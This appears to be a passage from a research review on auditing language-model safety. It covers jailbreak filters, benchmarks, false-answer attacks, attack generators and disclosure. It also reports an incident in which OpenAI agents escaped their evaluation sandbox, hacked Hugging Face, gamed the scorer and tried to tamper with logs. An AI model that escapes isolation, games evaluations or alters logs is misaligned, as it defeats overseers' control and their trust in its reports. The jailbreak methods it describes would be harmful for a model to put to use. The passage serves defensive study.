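Some filters use signals from inside the model to judge a prompt before the model answers it. Researchers usually test how well such a filter separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked whether these filters' scores also predict which attacks will succeed.

The test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each written in a plain version and a jailbreak version. On Llama-3.1-8B, the jailbreaks raised the share of harmful requests that produced harmful answers from 5% to 27%. The score still separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well, though its AUROC fell from 0.94 on the plain versions to 0.80 on the jailbreaks. But among the 100 harmful jailbreak prompts, its AUROC for predicting which would succeed was 0.22, meaning that it rated a randomly chosen failed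 attack as more harmful than a randomly chosen successful one 78% of the time.

A filter based on this score would therefore mostly block attacks that would have failed anyway. With a threshold meant to block 5% of harmless prompts, it stopped 31 of the 73 unsuccessful attacks and only four of the 27 successful ones.

A likely reason is that a model tends to refuse requests it detects as harmful, so the attacks that succeed are disproportionately the ones it fails to detect. The ranking was reversed for plain harmful requests, which fits this explanation. Luo and colleagues propose a related hypothesis, that jailbreaks weaken the signals of harm and separately affect whether the model complies.

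The reversal was stronger on Qwen, but on Mistral the score did about as well as guessing. Automated judges assigned the labels. A second judge counted only 14 of Llama's 27 successes as harmful, though the AUROC stayed at 0.22.

The result doesn't directly count against the reward gap, because these scores aren't reward gaps and Xie and colleagues tested the gap on whether attacks worked. Luo and colleagues also trained a classifier on attack outcomes using the same internal signals, and it predicted them well, with an AUROC of 0.93. On a different collection of jailbreak prompts, however, that approach reached only 0.73. The reward gap's AUROC of 0.97 comes from a single model released in 2023. Before relying on the gap for a model released in 2026, an auditor should have people label the model's answers to a sample of attacks and check that low gaps still go with harmful answers.

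### Newer open models under known attacks

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tested eight recent open-weight systems for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). It sent each system 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, first in plain form and then rewritten with published jailbreak techniques. Automated judges scored whether each answer treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it gave practical help. For most types of harm, an answer counted as unsafe if it got the top score on either question.

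The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for the jailbreak versions, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller systems, which include a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, averaged a gap of about 21 points. If each system counts equally, the five larger ones must have averaged a gap of roughly zero. This is some evidence that high success rates on small models don't carry over to larger, newer ones, at least for known attacks.

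Maple and colleagues divided the groups at 31 billion parameters and counted Gemma 4 31B, which had a negative gap, as large. Moving it to the group of smaller models would lower that group's average to below 16 points. With so few systems, the difference between the groups is only a rough indication.

The average also combines attacks with very different success rates. Role-play and template attacks led to unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that asked for a particular output structure did so 32.8% of the time. The rate was between 12.0% and 14.9% for encodings, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and small wording changes. For violent crime, the rate rose from 1.56% for plain requests to 16.67% for disguised ones, so a model can refuse nearly all plain requests of some type and still fail often when those requests are disguised.

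Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers to adversarially rewritten requests than to plain ones. The models may have failed to understand some of the rewritten requests, or learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The judges may also have missed harm in answers with unusual formats. Maple and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations using their results.

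The choice of requests may have contributed, because they kept only requests that had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of 12 screening models. Some systems therefore probably had plain-request failure rates high enough to fall under attack. Sexual content had the highest rate of unsafe answers to plain requests, at 20.31%, and was the only type of harm for which the average rate fell under attack.

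Putting harmless requests into the same jailbreak forms would help distinguish the first two explanations. A system that refuses because of the form would refuse these too, and one that can't understand the form would give irrelevant answers. The difference matters because a system that has only learned to recognise known jailbreak forms may fail on a new one. Llama-3.1-8B began to refuse harmless requests because of their form after one version of self-play.

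Errors by the judges make the small gaps even harder to interpret. On a calibration set with human labels, the judges passed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The second rate must be lower on the benchmark, because otherwise the judges would have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, and they flagged fewer than 19%. The benchmark's answers were presumably easier to judge, but the judges' error rates on them are unknown. If those rates differed by a few points between plain and rewritten requests, the difference could produce a gap like the 3.3 points for GPT-OSS 120B, or change its sign.

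The benchmark also leaves out closed models, longer conversations and agents that use tools. Its attacks were prepared before testing began, whereas ReMiss trains a generator against the particular model it attacks, so a system with a gap near zero could still be vulnerable to such a generator. The closest evidence for recent closed models is OpenAI's work with GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 resisted most of the held-out attacks, but these were mainly prompt injections and OpenAI ran the tests itself.

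### False answers to harmless questions

A model can also do harm by answering an innocent question wrongly. *Beyond Jailbreaks* (Zhou, Yang and Wang, 2025) introduced JailFlipBench to test for this. It contains 413 yes-or-no questions that could lead to someone being hurt if answered wrongly, on subjects such as health, machinery and weather. One example is whether a person can fly by holding an umbrella. Each question has a positive and a negative version, and each version appears in eight styles or languages, for a total of 6,608 test items.

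Ten models from 2024 and 2025 answered between 81.1% and 93.8% of the items correctly when asked neutrally. When the prompt openly requested a wrong answer, accuracy fell to between 17.2% and 78.0%, and with stricter instructions it was almost zero. These drops mostly measure how closely the models follow instructions. A user who asks for a false answer knows that it is false, so the main danger is that someone hides the instruction in a system prompt and lets other people ask the questions.

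The results without any attack are more worrying for ordinary users. Three leading models averaged 95.2% accuracy on the original questions. Rewriting the questions in slang lowered this to 85.5%, and making the wording more compact lowered it to 88.1%. Some of the lost accuracy may come from rewrites that made a question unclear.

A search aimed at refusals would miss these failures. On AdvBench, a lower reward gap usually means that the reward for a refusal has fallen relative to the reward for a harmful answer. For a question about mixing household chemicals, neither "yes" nor "no" is a refusal, so keyword matching would count both the true answer and the false one as successful attacks. A classifier for dangerous requests would not flag the question.

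The reward gap itself could work here, because it only requires people to agree which response is better. An auditor could make the true answer the preferred response and the false one the rejected response, then search for ordinary changes in wording that turn the gap negative. Zhou and colleagues adapted GCG to search for prompts that make a model give false answers. The best suffix for each question made Llama-3.1-8B give a false answer with a plausible explanation 61% of the time, and for 95% of questions at least one suffix worked. They didn't measure reward gaps, so these results don't show whether training had rewarded the false answers.

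### When the reward teaches cheating

Reward errors can cause harm without a hostile prompt. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet during cybersecurity evaluations. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a universal way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, in part by trying to tamper with logs.

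*The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (Huckins, 2026), drawing on OpenAI's technical account, reports that the company had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with one another. During training, the models had become increasingly likely to probe their surroundings for weaknesses. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes reward hacking as "a common problem in training and evaluations". The mechanism resembles misspecification at a single prompt. Suppose an agent that cheats passes a task and earns 1 point, while one that follows the rules fails and earns 0. The worse behaviour then earns more reward, and training makes cheating more likely on later tasks.

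ReMiss, Adv-RM, ARES and the other prompt- and response-generation methods did not find these failures. Searching for unusual prompts would probably have missed them, because the faults were in long sequences of actions that earned reward on ordinary tasks. A search for such errors would have to compare whole records of an agent's work and treat the honest attempt as the preferred response, even when it fails the task.

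### An audit tool that is also an attack tool

A generator that helps developers find failures can also help attackers exploit them. This risk extends to closed models, since the suffixes ReMiss generated for an open model also worked on closed GPT models. An attacker with a trained generator can produce new attacks in seconds and retrain it against a repaired model. Publishing a generator is therefore riskier than publishing a fixed list of prompts, which developers can train their models on.

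Maple and colleagues withheld their exact prompts, the names of the attacks and the code, and they keep the full records for authorised reviewers. They argue that secrecy also protects the benchmark, since developers could train on public prompts and raise their models' scores without making the models more robust in general. But most outsiders can't check the results without the withheld material. Disclosure is riskier for open-weight models, because a developer can't fix every copy that people have already downloaded.

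Secrecy gives only limited protection against a capable attacker. Xie and colleagues published their method, and training a generator against a 7-billion-parameter model took them less than a day on two chips. Withholding a trained generator mainly stops people who lack the skill or equipment to build one. That is still worthwhile, and researchers lose little by withholding it if they publish the objective and overall success rates and give the prompts to the affected developer and to independent auditors.

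### What only the developer can test

Outsiders can attack a model and, with the weights, measure its reward gap, but they can rarely query the reward model that trained it.

| Test | Outsider with text access | Outsider with the weights | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success and over-refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward gap | No | Yes, with a suitable reference model | Yes |
| Scores from the original reward model | No | Only if the developer released it | Yes, if it kept the model |
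| Which training runs rewarded a failure | No | No | Yes, if it kept the records |

The developer can also test its reward model for the kind of error TOMPA exposed, in which gibberish outscored good answers, before any policy learns to exploit it. An outsider with the weights can retrain the policy, but only the developer has the data and reward needed to repeat the original training with a correction.

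The Hugging Face investigation shows how limited even special access can be. Two staff members from METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, and a Redwood Research employee worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the agents' behaviour during the attack but not the earlier training that had rewarded cheating.

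METR has since called for investigations into whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Developers could publish some of the evidence about jailbreaks much sooner. Those that use their saved reward models to score responses to known jailbreaks could report how often the harmful answer scored higher than a refusal, without revealing the prompts. An independent auditor could confirm the figure by checking a random sample.
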